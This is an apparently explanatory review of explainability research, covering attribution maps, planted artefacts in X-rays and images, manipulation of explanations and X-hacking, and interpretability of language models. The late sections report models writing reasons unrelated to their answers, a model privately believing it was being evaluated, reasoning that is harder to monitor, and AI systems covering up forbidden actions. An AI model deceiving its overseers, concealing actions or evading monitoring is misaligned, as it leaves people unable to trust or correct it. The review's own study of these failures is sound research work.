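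A text experiment is better evidence because nobody planted the artefacts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to label messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94.0 per cent of held-out messages correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

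The researchers then removed many of these clues from the data and trained a second version, which scored only 88.6 per cent on held-out messages. But on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, it scored 69.0 per cent and the original 57.3 per cent. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the worse classifier. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two versions, and most chose the better one. Other workers improved the original by marking irrelevant words for deletion, in three rounds that took less than four minutes each.

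Anyone who sees "Posting" in an explanation can tell it is a bad reason. Other artefacts are harder to display. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". LIME could not explain this by hiding patches, because the tint covers the whole picture.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported previously unnoticed artefacts in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The study compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Both recognised horses very accurately.

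They used LRP, the single-image method that BiLRP extends to pairs of images, to explain the predictions. LRP divides the model's output among the pixels, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. On some pictures, the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the network's, and adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

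In this case a person could find the fault by looking at individual maps. Someone who looks at the maps for ten random horse pictures has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one picture with a tag. If only 1 per cent of the pictures had a tag, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed a method called SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a whole dataset into groups.

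SpRAy shrinks all the maps to the same size and links each one to those most like it. It then calculates numbers called eigenvalues from these links. If the maps form k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, so the number of small eigenvalues before a jump suggests how many distinct groups there are. A person looks at a few examples from each group and decides whether the model is using something sensible.

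For the older model, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The model used the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software fills in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Filling the borders another way strongly changed the network's output. This is the best evidence here that explanations can reveal an unknown artefact in a deep network, although a person still had to recognise that a blue border was a bad reason to label a picture an aeroplane.

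### Artefacts that users had not been warned about

Successes like these do not show how often explanations miss a fault. To measure that, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

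They then checked that each model really relied on the artefact. Let c be the artefact and j the class that had it in training. The score is the chance that adding c to an image from outside the predicted class j moves the prediction to j:

$$S = P\big(f(x + c) = j \ \big|\ f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a model faulty if S was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

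For the tag, they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 means two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is for faulty models and the second is for normal models, which ignored the tag.

| Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
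| Hand X-rays | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.81, 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.76, 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The methods found the tag in faulty models, but their maps of normal models looked much the same. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's map was closer to the ideal map for the normal model than for the faulty one. A developer who saw such a map could reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably showed when a model depended on the blurred background.

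A user who does not know about the tag may also examine only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. The maps did differ, as their similarity was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, which is fairly weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But a developer usually has no normal version of the model to compare with, and two normal models may also produce different maps.

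They tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction.

In the final experiment, 200 participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible artefacts. The table shows the median ratings.

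| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the participants who used TCAV rejected it with one. These results are slightly better for explanations than the paper's title suggests, because even without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions did not. But a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a model.

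This result can be reconciled with the earlier successes. The students in the husky experiment saw two revealing mistakes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues were experts looking for faults. Explanations may also work differently for text. Bastings and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that their success there depends on the method, the task and the kind of shortcut.

### A program that reads the explanations

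People may overlook information that an explanation contains. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human user with a classifier that had to decide from a single explanation whether the model being explained relied on an artefact.

For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of the classifier's accuracy across the three artefacts, for two collections of images.

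| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The fault could be detected from the 3dshapes maps even when the image had no artefact and belonged to a class that never had one in training, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that would alert a person.

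There is a mathematical reason for using a classifier in this way. If half the explanations come from faulty models, the lowest average error L that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$L_{\min} = 1 - \text{JS}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when faulty and normal models produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 when their explanations never overlap. It can be used whether the explanation is a map or a list of images, so it puts different methods on one scale. The trained classifiers were seldom good enough for their error to be a reliable estimate of this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

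The paper's title says that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" artefacts, but that is true only in a limited sense, because the classifier had trained on explanations of models with the same artefact. A developer who could build those models would already know about the artefact, and could more easily add it to some test images and see whether the answers changed. The experiment does show that explanations contain more information than people notice. A harder test would be to train the classifier on some artefacts and use it to find others.

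### Fragile and hand-picked explanations

An explanation can also mislead because somebody has interfered with it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, made tiny changes to images that left the predicted label the same but gave a very different attribution map. This is possible because many maps depend on the slope of the model's output f. For a smooth model and a small change d,

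$$f(x+d) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^\top d, \qquad \nabla f(x+d) - \nabla f(x) \approx H d$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. An attacker looks for a d that makes the first expression almost zero and the second one large. In a linear model H is zero, so the slope never changes and the attack fails.

A developer can get a convenient explanation without altering any images. Many models can reach the same test accuracy while relying on different features, as the 100 copies of BERT showed. The developer can train many of them and publish whichever has the most acceptable explanation. Sharma and colleagues (2025) call this X-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until the result looks significant. They showed that software that automatically trains and compares models makes this search easy.

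Suppose that only 5 per cent of equally accurate models seem to give little weight to a sensitive feature. A developer who trains 60 models independently has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. The explanation may describe that model accurately, but people who see only that model will get a false impression of what such models usually learn. Auditors could guard against this by asking how many models the developer trained and how it chose among them.

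### Using models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who studied COMPAS, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that if a post-hoc explanation always agreed with the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She also shows that attribution maps of a dog photograph look almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

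Her other main argument is that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, at least when the data consist of meaningful entries in a table. The evidence on COMPAS and the additive pneumonia model supports this. With an interpretable model, a doctor or judge can check the actual rule.

The argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Even a simple model can be unreadable. The husky classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs came from an early layer of a neural network, so its weights would have meant nothing to a user. People can also overlook a bad rule when they can see it, especially if it looks reasonable.

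### Testing what a model does

Others think that high-stakes models need better tests more than they need explanations. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares such models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Many plausible theories about why a treatment should work have also turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful evidence of accuracy and benefit matters more than an account of the mechanism.

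*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations can create unjustified confidence. An attribution map of a chest X-ray shows which region mattered to the model but not which feature of that region, and doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. The paper recommends testing models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals.

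Experiments support this position well. HANS exposed the word-order shortcut, and paired résumés exposed hiring bias, without any explanation of the model. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

However, testing for a fault also requires somebody to suspect it. A hospital could run a trial to find out whether a model helps patients overall, but an average benefit could hide harm to a small group. The drug comparison is also limited, because developers can replace a model every few months, long before a trial of the old one is finished.

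Some newer tests search for faults without a specific suspicion. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examined models that rank pictures by how well they match a word. Their program uses a second model to write captions for all the pictures and extracts the things the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "tie". For each thing e, it compares how often e appears in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection:

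$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person" using one model, AIMV2, the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points larger among the top pictures than in the whole collection. Smiling people were over-represented by 12.3 points. The researchers checked 15 such associations, from several models, on a second collection of faces, and 14 went in the same direction.

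The captions can be unreliable without reversing the result. If the captioning model mentions e in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that do not, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. With α at 70 per cent and β at 10 per cent, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. This assumes that the captioning model makes the same errors on top-ranked pictures as on the rest, which may be false if the two models share a bias. The program also finds only what a caption would mention, so it would probably find a hospital tag before a difference in image compression.

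### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Language models can write out their reasoning, which anyone can read without special tools and which sometimes exposes a fault. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, for example, a reader could see that the model had subtracted the five small ones.

A model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. Training usually rewards correct or helpful answers, and a model may get that reward whether or not its written reasons are the real ones. GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent, so its description of the lungs cannot have come from an image. The written reasons in the hiring experiment may have influenced the decisions, but a rejected applicant who read them would not have learned that race or gender made the difference.

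Researchers can test a written explanation by changing something they suspect affects the answer. If the answer changes but the explanation does not mention that cause, the explanation is incomplete. Researchers must again suspect a cause before they can test for it, and an explanation that passes may still omit a different one.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

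### Looking at features inside the network

Researchers who study a network's internal features hope to avoid both problems. A reliable list of the features behind a prediction would include the hospital tag even if nobody had suspected it, and would not depend on what the model wrote. The edit that reduced hiring bias shows that researchers can find and change an internal direction for race, but in that case they knew in advance what to look for.

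A recent method tries to describe internal activity without that knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns the numbers in a layer into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. A description that leaves out important information therefore leads to a poor reconstruction.

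In a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported this with other methods. They also gave the descriptions to AI agents and asked them to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

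This comes closer to finding an unknown fault than most of the earlier experiments did. But the training does not directly require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could in principle learn to use sentences that help the reconstruction without meaning what they appear to mean, which is why the checks with other methods matter.

Single units may also be more useful than researchers once thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each unit of a language model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. The comparison is less helpful for finding a shortcut that a model learned from the start, because no earlier version lacks the fault. In the same study, units used to detect harmful text generally beat a keyword search but usually did less well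 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most units in modern networks are understandable as they are. He thinks the units of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, were so hard to read because of the network's design, not because of superposition. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for other networks, researchers could study units directly without separating their features with a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a unit with a clear meaning can still be part of a shortcut, and someone would have to notice that the network uses it for the wrong purpose.

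These tests mostly concern hidden behaviour in language models, and several of the faults were planted. They do not show that the same methods would have found the tags in the X-rays or the blue borders around the aeroplanes.

Two leading research teams have given up complete understanding as their main short-term aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific practical problems in 2025. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes monitoring models for intentions they do not write down and investigating incidents, including cases in which AI systems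 attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In those investigations, researchers already know about the failure from the model's behaviour and study its internal activity to find the cause.
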